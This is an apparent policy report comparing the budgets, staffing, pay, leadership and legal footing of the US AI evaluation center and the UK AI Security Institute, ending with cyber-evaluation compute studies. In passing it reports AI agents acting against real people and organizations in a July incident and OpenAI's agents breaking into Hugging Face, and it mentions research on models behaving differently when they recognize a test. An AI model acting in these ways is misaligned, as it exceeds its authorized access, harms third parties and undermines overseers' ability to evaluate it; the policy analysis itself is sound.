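| 70 more people building tests | $7.9 | $115.8 |

In the think tank's baseline estimate, salaries affect the total cost far more than compute does. A 10 percent rise in pay adds $8.4 million, while a 10 percent rise in compute adds about $0.6 million. But compute needs can grow much faster than federal pay. If compute spending doubled three times, it would rise from $5.7 million to about $45.5 million and bring the total to $124 million, even with no new hires.

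### Tests that last for years

In the estimate, the largest workstream has 70 people building evaluations and standards. According to the Institute for Progress, finished tests "can run for many years before needing major updates", so the builders could later move to other work, such as running the tests.

Recent experience makes that look optimistic. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, which the company Scale AI developed with the center. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best scored about 67 percent. A test on which the best models already score two-thirds cannot measure many more generations of progress. Models also "overfit" to widely shared tests, as Scale's Max Fenkell put it, meaning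 they learn the test rather than the skill. Scale is withholding the DualChem data for that reason, but this won't help once models are good enough to answer all the questions.

Building a replacement can also be slow. Scale and the center announced their partnership in February 2025, and this first benchmark came out 20 months later. Some of the work should last longer, such as grading software, secure facilities and methods for recruiting human participants.

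Suppose a full set of tests takes 140 person-years to build. If the set lasted seven years, 20 people could keep replacing it. If it lasted two years, replacing it would take all 70 builders. The $84 million budget would still be enough, because it already includes 70 builders every year, but none of them would be free to become the promised extra testers. If the set lasted one year, the center would need 140 builders and a total budget of about $116 million.

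### The comparison with Britain

The think tank calculated that the US would spend $850 million a year on its center if it gave the center the same share of total government spending as the UK gives its institute. This figure is hard to reproduce. ABC News put the center's $10 million at about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget, and Transformer reported that the UK institute had almost six times the center's $15 million. Both reports imply a budget of about $80 million to $90 million for the UK institute. For the calculation to give $850 million, the US government would have to spend about ten times as much as the British government.

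The actual ratio is closer to four, since the US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year and the British government about $1.8 trillion. At that ratio, matching the UK's share would cost about $310 million to $350 million. The think tank may have counted only British departmental budgets, which leave out state pensions, most benefits and debt interest.

Even a correct ratio would be a poor guide to need, because testing a model costs about the same whichever government does it. Both countries have the same few labs to evaluate, and higher public spending doesn't mean a country needs more test runs. Applied to a country with a hundredth of Britain's public spending, the same rule would provide less than $1 million, enough for about two people at $456,000 each. The US does have reasons to spend more than Britain, since most of the leading labs are American and the center has a much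 larger government to advise. Those reasons have little to do with total public spending, but they might justify two or three times the British budget.

Spending per employee is a more useful comparison. Transformer reported that the UK institute had more than three times the center's staff and almost six times its money, so it has somewhat less than twice as much per person. The think tank's estimate of $84 million for 184 people with enough compute would give the center less per person than it has today. Some of the British money may pay for research elsewhere, but the comparison is another hint that the estimate is too low.

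### Other estimates

The Federation of American Scientists memo, which a policy fellow wrote during a six-month part-time program, proposes an annual budget of $67 million to $155 million for 80 to 150 technical staff. Setup would cost another $155 million to $275 million. Spreading the setup cost over five years raises the yearly total to between $98 million and $210 million. The upper figure is two and a half times the think tank's estimate, for about the same number of technical and policy staff. The America First Policy Institute, which supports President Trump's agenda, recommends $50 million to $100 million a year but does not itemize the costs.

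These estimates overlap partly because each group used the UK institute's size or budget as a point of comparison, so they are not independent.

Some on the free-market right also support a larger budget. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), in the Manhattan Institute's magazine City Journal, argues that the center has the right focus but too little capacity. In August 2026 Fist and colleagues went further and called $84 million a minimum. They want the center to place staff inside labs and to contract with labs on safety research, for instance by subsidizing their computing. The $7.1 million for contracts and grants would cover little of this, and the contracts would make the center a funder of the companies it tests.

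### Leaving more of the work to others

The $84 million estimate already relies a good deal on labs and universities. An interviewer on Lawfare asked why the government shouldn't simply rely on them, since they already do a lot of safety research. The estimate includes few staff for testing general abilities because industry does that well, and it assumes that outsiders will do much of the research on backdoors and that other agencies will help develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. A cheaper center would have to hand over part of what remains, which is mostly the independent and classified work that governments set up evaluators to do.

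Private testers could take on some of the work. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale could "easily go build this over and over again" in any field the government cares about, leaving officials to analyze the results and make policy. Scale has a commercial interest in that arrangement, and Meta, which trains frontier models, bought 49 percent of the company in 2025. The center would still need staff skilled enough to notice when a contractor's test was poor. Another option is a federally funded research laboratory outside the center, which the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* says would allow work on a larger scale and make recruiting easier. This would move much of the cost to another part of the budget.

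Another objection is that the center shouldn't get more money until the rules are clearer. The National Taxpayers Union's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* warns that federal capacity to evaluate AI is growing faster than the framework for governing it. Fist and colleagues, who want much more money for the center, also consider its autonomy and access to senior officials more important than its size. The center already has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, according to Transformer, but labs and other agencies don't have to listen to them.

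However, legal authority would not make up for a shortage of testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require the center to evaluate models before release, with a deadline after which the developer could release the model anyway. If the center lacked the staff to finish in time, the requirement would have little force. The analysis also questions building a private testing industry from scratch when there are only about five frontier labs. It argues that with so few companies to cover, government testers could be faster and more independent.

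## The UK AI Security Institute: money, headcount and legal footing

Managers at the UK institute know roughly how much money they will have until March 2030, while the US center is working under stopgap funding that covers 72 days. But the UK institute exists by ministers' decision rather than by act of Parliament. In 2026 it changed directors, lost its full-time chief technology officer and moved to a different part of government.

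### Totals and annual budgets

Published figures for the institute's funding differ mainly because some are annual budgets and others cover several years.

| Amount | What it is | Period |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | Initial funding for the 2023 taskforce | A total, not a yearly budget |
| £66 million | Annual budget | April 2025 to March 2026 |
| £240 million | Spending review allocation | April 2026 to March 2030, at £60 million a year |
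| £360 million | Government backing, as reported in May 2026 | Not stated |
| £120 million | Extra money announced in October 2026 | Not stated |

The £240 million came from the June 2025 spending review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The yearly amounts appear in DSIT (2025), a set of research budgets from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the institute at the time. The department called its figures a guide, and it kept the freedom to move money between years and to take it away from work that wasn't delivering.

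DSIT said the money was meant "to maintain current operations". The budget falls by 9 percent, from £66 million in 2025–26 to £60 million in 2026–27, and then stays flat through 2029–30. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, it will buy about 16 percent less in 2029–30 than it did in 2025–26. So until October 2026, Britain planned for its evaluator to do slightly less each year while the models it tests improved. The same plan more than doubles the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative science, from £184 million to £400 million. In July a Liberal Democrat peer, Mike Dixon, put the leading companies' AI spending for the year at about £500 billion, which is more than £8,000 for every pound in the institute's budget.

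The £360 million comes from the New York Times article in The Star, which gives no breakdown. The article appeared five months before the October announcement of another £120 million, so the figure matches the sum of that money and the £240 million allocation only by coincidence. It probably includes earlier spending. Subtracting £240 million and the £66 million for 2025–26 leaves £54 million for everything before April 2025, about half of the £100 million promised to the taskforce. The taskforce and the young institute may have spent only part of that money, or the £360 million may be £60 million a year multiplied by six years. If the £360 million runs to 2030, the £120 million announced in October brings the total to £480 million.

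An Associated Press report in ABC News put the US center's $10 million at one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget, a comparison that is easier to reproduce. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, converts £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, £60 million is about eight times the US figure. The AP therefore seems to have used the £60 million annual allocation without the October money.

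HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced that money on October 24, four days before the annual budget. It is for testing new systems, research and technical standards. The entry for the institute gives no period, although the same announcement promises "£10 million per year" for studying AI's effect on jobs. The period makes a large difference to what the institute can do in any one year:

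| If the £120 million covers | Extra per year | Annual budget | Compared with the US center's $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | £120 million | £180 million | 24 times |
| Two years | £60 million | £120 million | 16 times |
| Three years | £40 million | £100 million | 13 times |
| Four years | £30 million | £90 million | 12 times |

The added money could cover four years, the length of the current spending review, or three, which is what remains of it after this financial year. Either way, it would raise the annual budget by at least half. The increase came outside the normal cycle, when the existing settlement was only 16 months old. British multi-year budgets can evidently change partway through, at least when ministers are worried enough to add money.

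### Research grants

Some of this money goes to outside researchers rather than testing. The largest such program on record is the Alignment Project, which supports work on making AI systems follow human goals. It distributes up to £27 million, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 written answer from Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister. The project is a consortium, so some of that money comes from other funders. A smaller Challenge Fund has £5 million for work on threats such as misuse and the failure of critical systems, with grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

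The government hasn't published how the institute's budget is split between grants and testing. As a rough upper limit, grants would take just under £11 million a year, or 18 percent of a £60 million budget, if the institute alone paid for both grant programs over three years.

Salaries don't account for most of the rest. The institute pays staff below the senior leadership no more than £145,000, so 100 technical employees would cost at most £14.5 million, or about £20 million if pensions and payroll taxes add 40 percent. That leaves nearly half the budget for computing, contractors, buildings and non-technical staff. By contrast, the Institute for Progress allotted 23 percent of its proposed American budget to things other than staff. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because only the British one includes non-technical staff, but the British institute seems to need substantial funding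 beyond salaries.

### Staff and where they came from

The Star reported in May 2026 that the AI Security Institute had "roughly 100 employees", but the newspaper probably counted only technical staff or rounded down. In June the institute listed more than 100 technical staff and, separately, teams for policy, operations and strategy, so its full workforce must be well over 100. DSIT (2026), its parent department's annual report, also gave a figure of more than 100 technical staff in July. The Institute for Progress describes a ratio of six to ten technical employees per support employee. At that ratio, 100 technical staff would have 10 to 17 support staff, not counting anyone who works on policy.

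The taskforce was a small team in 2023, so it grew to this size in less than three years. Growth may have slowed since. The AI Security Institute said in March 2026 that it had "over 100" technical staff, and Narayan used almost the same words in October. The government may not have updated the number, but a budget meant to maintain current operations wouldn't pay for many more people.

The technical staff come from AI companies, universities and nonprofit research groups. Chief scientist Geoffrey Irving and research director Chris Summerfield have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The policy and operations staff include people from the prime minister's office and the national security agencies. This mix is useful because the institute has to understand both how labs build models and how attackers might use them.

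Some of the institute's testers are examining their former employers' products. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs the institute, backed Anthropic early and sold his stake after joining. He called that an "expensive" choice, since the company's value has risen enormously. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, by contrast, took a lobbying job at Anthropic while continuing to chair the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In September 2026 the chair of the Commons science committee complained that this was a "clear conflict of interest".

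### New leaders and a new department

At the start of summer 2026, the institute's interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Henry de Zoete was director by early September, and by late November he shared the title with Nate Burnikell.

Jade Leung, who had helped establish the institute and build its research program, stepped down as full-time chief technology officer at the end of September. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributed the change to personal circumstances. Leung also stopped advising the prime minister on AI, but stayed at the institute as vice-chair while taking a part-time fellowship at Stanford. In the announcement, the Cabinet Office promised a new adviser to the prime minister but did not mention a new chief technology officer.

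This turnover was gentler than the one in Washington, where the government fired a director within days. Hogarth provided some continuity, and Leung remained available for advice. Still, the institute lost its senior technical manager two months after its agents acted against real people and organizations, while it was rebuilding the security of its most dangerous tests.

The institute also changed departments after Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and broke up DSIT. It went to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, while most of DSIT's research funding went to a new business and science ministry, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, told the Lords that such a reorganization takes 12 months, "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models", and asked for assurances that the institute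 would keep its momentum. The government replied by pointing to Narayan, who had become AI minister and now attends cabinet.

Tarassenko's worry is reasonable, because a new parent department can mean new rules for hiring and buying computers. But the move also has advantages, since the institute is now much closer to the prime minister, and the £120 million arrived three months later. Critics of the US center worry that a similar shift toward the White House could lead to political interference with its findings. The British institute has continued to publish since its move.

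### What the money has bought

By July 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT. That is about one a month since its founding. The total doesn't show how much effort each test took, and a few days of automated questions might count the same as several weeks of expert work. The monthly rate is still much higher than the four public reports a year that NIST expects from the US center without extra money, although that target leaves out unpublished tests.

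The institute studies hacking, chemical and biological weapons, criminal misuse and systems that act on their own. It also studies whether chatbots can manipulate people and whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. This breadth is one of the clearest benefits of a larger budget, since a team of a few dozen could hardly include specialists in all these subjects. The Star reported that the institute's testers have found serious gaps in the safeguards of every leading model they have examined.

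Some of the institute's work is useful to other evaluators. Anyone can download its Inspect software and use it to run tests, and DSIT, its parent department, says the software has become "an international reference point". The institute has also published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* and a study of chatbots' effect on political opinions. In October, it published an initial list of areas where technical standards need work.

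The institute can publish quickly. It released its findings on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview six days after the company announced the model. Testers had access before the announcement, so the evaluation took longer than six days, but the results came out while companies and governments were still deciding how to respond.

The July incident is the main weakness in this record. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations for about two months while labs were releasing stronger models. It was already among the best-funded evaluators in the world when its controls failed, although a bigger budget could have paid for better monitoring.

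### An institute without a statute

No law defines the UK institute's duties or guarantees that it will continue to exist. Legally, it has been a directorate, a unit within a government department, so a minister can rename it, move it or reduce its budget without a vote on a bill. The technology secretary announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" in its name at a conference in Munich in February 2025. Ten days later, he wrote to the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud (Kyle, 2025).

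As a result, Parliament has only a loose hold on the institute. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet its staff for an inquiry. The institute did not confirm a meeting for almost two months, then offered a date when members would be away. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), wrote, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament." The institute was dealing with a security incident and a change of department in those weeks, which may explain the delay. A body with a statutory duty to report to Parliament would have found it harder to delay the meeting.

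The institute has so far benefited from ministers' goodwill. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, founded it, and two Labour prime ministers have kept it. Burnham has called it a "global asset" and publicly given Sunak credit for it. Support from both main parties protects the institute better than a four-year spending plan does, but it would help little if a future government wanted to please the labs or needed to save money.

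Successive ministers have also declined to make the institute a regulator. When the minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, was asked in July 2025 whether it would get statutory powers, she answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". A medical regulator, for example, would oversee an AI tool that diagnoses disease, and a financial regulator one that approves loans. When a member of the Lords asked that October about "binding regulatory functions", Baroness Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, described the institute's commitment to scientific research. In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop systems with dangerous offensive abilities. Narayan repeated the point-of-use policy and said the institute's role was to build evidence for government decisions.

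The policy works poorly for the risks that the institute studies. A general model that can break into computer networks has no single point of use, and the harm may come from someone who ignores regulators. The sensible time to intervene is before release, but at that stage only the lab has the model, and the institute can examine it only if the lab invites it to.

### The argument over a bill

Pressure for a law grew after the summer's security incidents. On September 4 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan, in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also called for a dedicated AI bill. Its main concerns were discrimination, privacy and people's ability to seek a remedy, so a law that addressed them wouldn't necessarily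 give anyone the power to test a frontier model. The government missed its November 14 deadline for replying.

Narayan's language had shifted by October 12. In a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but warned against relying on law alone. Narayan cited the factory inspectorate of 1833, which Britain set up because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison supports funding an expert institute. It also supports the case for legislation, because factory inspectors had a legal right to enter a mill without the owner's consent, while the institute's testers have no such right of access.

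Eleven days later, the political magazine The House asked in a headline whether the institute was still fit for purpose. Ros Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the US and China, but described it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. The institute does well at its original purpose, which is to tell the government what models can do. Its critics increasingly want someone to stop a dangerous release, which it was never designed to do. The £120 million announced the next day helps only with the original purpose.

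On November 29 the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

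That article also attributes to the letter the statement that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows that Burnham said this himself, between two quotations from the letter. The directors were more cautious and said it was highly uncertain how far the process would go.

Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee on November 30 and published it the same day. Civil servants who run a testing body rarely issue such stark public warnings, so the episode is some evidence that the institute can speak freely. The evidence is limited because the warning supported Burnham's plan to put AI at the center of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and a letter that embarrassed the prime minister would be a better test.

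Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement: human control, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and using AI for good. Verification could involve placing outside experts inside labs, but Burnham didn't say whether labs would have to accept them. Britain would need a law to make this compulsory, while a voluntary arrangement would be a more intensive version of what the institute already does. Burnham hopes G20 leaders will approve the principles at their summit, which isn't until November 2027.

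### The case for staying informal

The best argument against turning the institute into a regulator is that labs cooperate with it because it isn't one. A lab that shares an unfinished model with a regulator is handing over possible evidence against itself, and its lawyers will want to control what the testers see. When a lab works with the institute instead, its engineers can talk to the institute's engineers. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, told The New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us."

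Informality also saves time. A regulator usually has to consult on its rules and defend its decisions in court, while the institute can redesign a test as soon as a new model makes the old one too easy. The institute tells recruits that its structure lets it "operate like a startup". The approach has produced results. In June, a minister told the Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organizations with access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

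British law might not have secured that access anyway, since most leading labs are American and would probably obey the US government if its orders conflicted with Britain's. In the same debate, a peer pointed out that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off non-US citizens from the two models.

The weakness of this case is that trust can make testers cautious. An evaluator that needs a company's invitation to test its next model has a reason to be tactful about the current one. The institute's published findings don't suggest that it has gone easy on anyone, but it keeps much of its research private, where outsiders can't check it. Its researchers also don't learn how companies train their leading models, which suggests that labs still withhold commercial secrets.

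Parliament could try to keep the benefits of informality by giving legal powers to a separate regulator and leaving the institute as a scientific adviser. Labs would then have less reason to fear the institute's testers, but they might share less if the institute passed its findings to the regulator. Without those findings, the regulator would need to hire its own experts from the same small group of people.

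## Government pay against AI company pay

The UK institute and the US center both pay an experienced model tester at most about $195,000 a year under their normal arrangements. OpenAI's advertised salaries for similar work start at nearly twice that, excluding any shares. Pay rules also limit what a public evaluator can offer, so a bigger budget wouldn't necessarily close the gap.

### What five employers offer

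Recent advertisements describe jobs that are similar enough to compare, though not identical. The UK AI Security Institute sought researchers to attack models' safeguards in its *Misuse Red Team* notice, which closed on September 30, 2026. In December 2025, the US center sought a research scientist to design evaluations, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do on their own, advertised for research staff in 2026.

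OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* and Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* both involve building tests for AI agents. Built In's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is a copy of an Anthropic advertisement for safety researchers in London, which allows a comparison within one city. The table converts pounds at about $1.345, the rate The Star used in May 2026.

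| Employer | Advertised salary | Beyond salary |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute, London | £65,000–£145,000 ($87,000–$195,000) | Pension contribution of 28.97% of base pay |
| US center, Washington or San Francisco | $120,579–$195,200 | Federal benefits |
| METR, Berkeley | $250,000–$450,000 | Retirement contributions matched up to 8% of salary |
| OpenAI, San Francisco | $380,000–$500,000 | Shares |
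| Anthropic, San Francisco | $320,000–$850,000 | Shares |
| Anthropic, London | £260,000–£370,000 ($350,000–$498,000) | Shares |

The British pay range also covers junior staff, so its top is the fairest figure for a senior researcher. In London, Anthropic's lowest salary is 79 percent higher than the institute's highest.

METR is the most awkward comparison for governments. It has no product to sell and does much the same work as a public evaluator, yet its *Careers* page promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". Its lowest advertised salary is about the maximum that federal rules generally allow, and it would consider paying exceptional researchers well above $450,000. Organizations that test AI in the public interest can therefore pay more than governments do, although METR can't match the shares that push some lab packages into the millions.

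The gap has also widened quickly. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) listed a salary of $295,000 to $445,000. By June, OpenAI was offering $380,000 to $500,000 for the same role, which raised the minimum by 29 percent in about four months. The new maximum is not far below the $555,000 that Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI had offered its next head of preparedness, an executive responsible for reducing the harms of its technology.

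Anthropic's London salaries rose too. It advertised the safety role at £250,000 to £270,000 in January, and by June the maximum was £370,000. METR has had to follow the market, and its 2024 range for a research scientist was $158,000 to $365,000. The UK institute's maximum hasn't changed since 2025.

### Britain's technical allowance

Base pay for British civil service grades is far below the totals in the table. At the institute's top advertised level, the base is £74,605, and a "technical talent allowance" of £70,395 makes up the rest. The government's separate pay framework for digital and data specialists does not cover the institute's research jobs, because they require deep expertise in frontier AI.

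The AI Security Institute tells applicants that the allowance is part of their normal paycheck and that they can spend it however they like, but it doesn't count toward their pension. At the top level, the employer contributes about £21,600 a year ($29,000) to the pension. The same percentage of the full salary, including the allowance, would be £42,000.

The allowance also shrinks when base pay goes up. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, a copy of an advertisement from 2025, lists the same £145,000 total, with £68,770 in base pay and £76,230 in allowance. Since then the base has risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount, so a researcher at the top level got a slightly better pension but no raise.

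### American routes above the scale

The US center's research scientist job has the official title "IT Specialist". NIST has its own pay system, which links pay to performance, but the job's $195,200 maximum is the top of the ordinary federal scale for Washington. The same range applies in San Francisco, where the center competes with labs based there.

In a later notice, the center, then called CAISI, advertised for a "Member of Technical Staff" under direct-hire authority, which NIST can use for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. This authority lets managers skip the usual ranking of applicants and the preference for veterans, which can make hiring faster but doesn't raise the salary ceiling.

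NIST can pay more by creating special senior scientific and technical posts or by using the "excepted service", which covers federal jobs outside the normal competitive hiring rules. The Institute for Progress expects the center to need these routes for senior researchers and team leads. Even so, federal pay is capped at around $250,000, which the America First Policy Institute describes as a fraction of what industry offers "even to median AI talent".

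The center can also borrow staff from other agencies at no charge, and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets it bring in people temporarily from universities and think tanks. The home organization typically keeps paying the person's salary and benefits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, so a professor doesn't have to drop to a federal salary. An engineer at an AI company doesn't have this option, because the act is meant for universities and nonprofits.

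Neither the center's advertisements nor the Institute for Progress gives a count of people hired above the ordinary scale, so it is unknown how often the center uses any of these routes. The think tank regards borrowed staff as a stopgap that couldn't support even its $26 million version of the center.

### Does pay decide who comes?

The UK institute has more than three times the US center's staff, but their pay ceilings are almost identical in dollars, so the ceilings can't explain the gap. Budget is the obvious difference, but the two evaluators also recruit from very different pools.

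The US center requires American citizenship. The UK institute can hire almost any nationality for technical work and sponsors visas, although its non-technical staff must meet civil service nationality rules. Xander Davies, who co-leads the team in the red-team advertisement, is a 25-year-old American who joined the institute after Harvard instead of taking a tech job in San Francisco. Many researchers at the labs are foreign, so the US citizenship rule probably excludes a large share of qualified people, whatever the center pays.

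Security vetting further narrows Britain's pool for sensitive jobs. The red-team job requires only a baseline check, with a strong preference for people who could pass a counterterrorism check. The AI Security Institute's July 2026 advertisement for *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* specifies a higher clearance, normally with five years of UK residence. The careers page gives two years as the usual minimum for that clearance. Either rule could exclude someone who has just arrived from California, even if the institute offered a higher salary.

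Good figures on vacancies are scarce. NIST's AI program was well short of its planned staffing in fiscal 2025, but probationary employees were also fired that year, so low pay is only one possible cause. In Britain, the institute's careers page lists an opening for a workplace technology engineer and none for researchers. The institute probably doesn't have many empty research posts, unless it is waiting for its new funding before advertising them.

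Neither government publishes how long it takes to hire a tester. The British hiring process for red-team roles can have six stages, including a research interview, a technical assessment and a final meeting with senior leaders. METR's process includes work tests and often a two-day in-person trial, so long selection processes aren't only a government problem. The America First Policy Institute does, however, call federal hiring "slow and bureaucratic".

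Some excellent people have joined the public evaluators despite the lower pay. Many of the UK institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages, according to The Star. In *Why I joined AISI*, Geoffrey Irving wrote that he left the labs for his first government job because coordination on AI was important and under-resourced. Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning models at OpenAI, was the US center's head of AI safety in July 2026.

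These examples are weak evidence of how many people low pay deters, because researchers who stay at a lab for the money rarely say so. Low pay probably also changes the mix of applicants, since it is easier to accept at 25, or after several years of earning shares at a lab, than in mid-career with children and a London mortgage.

There is even less evidence on departures. The AI Security Institute now lists Irving as a former chief scientist and the Oxford professor Yarin Gal as a former research director. Those titles alone don't show whether either moved to a lab, a university or another role at the institute.

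Public evaluators have attractions besides pay. The UK institute offers its staff freedom to publish and no pressure to ship products. It also offers early access to models from several competing labs, which no single lab can offer its own staff. But the labs control that access. If they withdrew it, the institute would be unable to test models before release and would lose one of its best ways to attract recruits.

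Britain could afford to pay its evaluators more. Raising 100 technical staff from the current maximum of £145,000 to £260,000, the bottom of Anthropic's London range, would cost £11.5 million a year before payroll taxes and pensions. The true cost would be higher because many of them earn less than the maximum. The £11.5 million is 19 percent of the institute's planned £60 million budget, and October's extra £120 million could cover it for a decade. For a US center with 25 staff, a raise from $195,000 to $350,000 would cost $3.9 million a year, almost 40 percent of its appropriation. Britain's main obstacle is therefore the pay ceiling, while the US would have to find the money as well as change its rules.

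### Tours of duty

If governments can't match lab salaries, they can ask people to accept lower pay for a while. Kratsios endorsed this kind of "tour of duty" in July 2026, and some of the UK institute's staff use the same phrase. A researcher leaves industry for a few years, brings up-to-date knowledge of how labs work, and can later return to a lab salary.

Someone who could earn OpenAI's minimum of $380,000 would give up $370,000 in salary by working for two years at $195,000, or $740,000 over four years. They would also give up any shares they would have received, which at a fast-growing lab could be worth far more than the salary.

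The US center's contracts already suit this arrangement. The "Member of Technical Staff" appointment can be extended for up to four years without a new competition. But the job may begin with a one-year trial, after which employment ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". Candidates would therefore face a lot of uncertainty as well as a large pay cut.

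Recent firings make the government's offer harder to believe. At a House hearing in January 2026, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked Kratsios how the government could recruit for its new US Tech Force after dismissing technologists in 2025. Kratsios called them "separate issues" (Government Executive, 2026), but candidates deciding whether to leave a secure job may take the firings into account. Transformer suggested that writing the center into law could help it attract talent by making it more stable, which would cost much less than matching lab salaries.

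Short tours also create a lot of turnover. With 25 staff, the center would have to replace 12 or 13 people a year if each stayed two years, and about six if each stayed four. Each newcomer has to learn the test suites and may need a security clearance. Tours would work best alongside permanent staff who know why earlier tests failed.

### People who have worked for the labs they test

A tester hired from a lab may still own shares in it, have friends there or hope to return. The shares are the easiest of these conflicts to remove. Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, sold his Anthropic stake. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," he told The New York Times in an article reprinted by The Star. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked likely to reach $900 billion. Without dilution, a stake worth $100,000 at the beginning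 of 2023 would be worth $22.5 million at that valuation. A rule that everyone must sell their shares is clearly right for people who judge a company's models, but it can cost a recruit much more than the pay cut.

The US center relies on disclosure. New technical staff must file a financial report within 30 days of starting and every year after that. Ethics officials can use these reports to keep staff from testing companies they have invested in. The reports are confidential, so outsiders have to trust that this happens.

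When the government borrows staff, their home organization may keep paying them. Under Biden, Georgetown University kept paying Benjamin Buchanan while he helped the administration write its AI policies, and the government reimbursed the university every month. Reimbursement removes most of the concern about who is paying. Without it, a university or think tank whose donors care about AI policy could be funding a federal tester.

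None of these remedies addresses the conflict of interest created by a tester's next job. A tester who expects to apply to Anthropic in two years has a reason to be gentle with Anthropic now, even without owning any shares. Making testers wait before joining a company whose models they had tested would reduce the temptation, but it would also make a tour of duty more expensive for recruits unless the government paid them while they waited. The two evaluators' job advertisements don't mention a waiting period, although general civil service rules may impose one.

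Washington has also taken concern about lab ties too far. The administration forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as the US center's director because of his connection to the company, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Transformer attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. The center still employed Christiano, who came from OpenAI, so the removal doesn't look like part of a consistent rule about conflicts of interest. Few people from a lab will apply if they can lose the job because the administration dislikes their former employer.

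Excluding former lab employees altogether would be a worse mistake. They know which settings bring out a model's full abilities, what access to ask for and when a company's explanation doesn't make sense. Their knowledge matters because the UK institute doesn't learn how labs train their leading models. They can't share trade secrets, but they have a good idea of what is normal at a lab.

There is also some evidence that former lab employees aren't lenient with their old employers. The UK institute employs people from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Transformer noted that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found, and none from the US center. Outsiders can't see what the institute left out, but a team protecting its friends would be unlikely to have produced these findings.

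The most practical safeguard is to keep staff off tests of their former employer's models for a year or two and have a colleague with no ties to the company check the results. The UK institute, with more than 100 technical staff, can probably do this without much trouble. At the US center, testing one model might take most of the available hacking specialists. If three of five had come from OpenAI, the center would have to either accept a conflict of interest or run a much weaker test of OpenAI's models.

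## What the UK institute's cyber tests show about compute

Besides skilled staff, an evaluation needs computing power for every attempt the model makes. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published several studies of how much computing power affects the results. AISI's research briefing *More compute, more capability* argues that a small token budget can make a model look less capable than it is. It also warns that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive," which MLex reported on July 3 in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

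### Results at larger token budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes most of the experiments behind the briefing. The team tested 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on seven sets of tasks, though it didn't test every model on every set. It ran ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. It ran five on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million.

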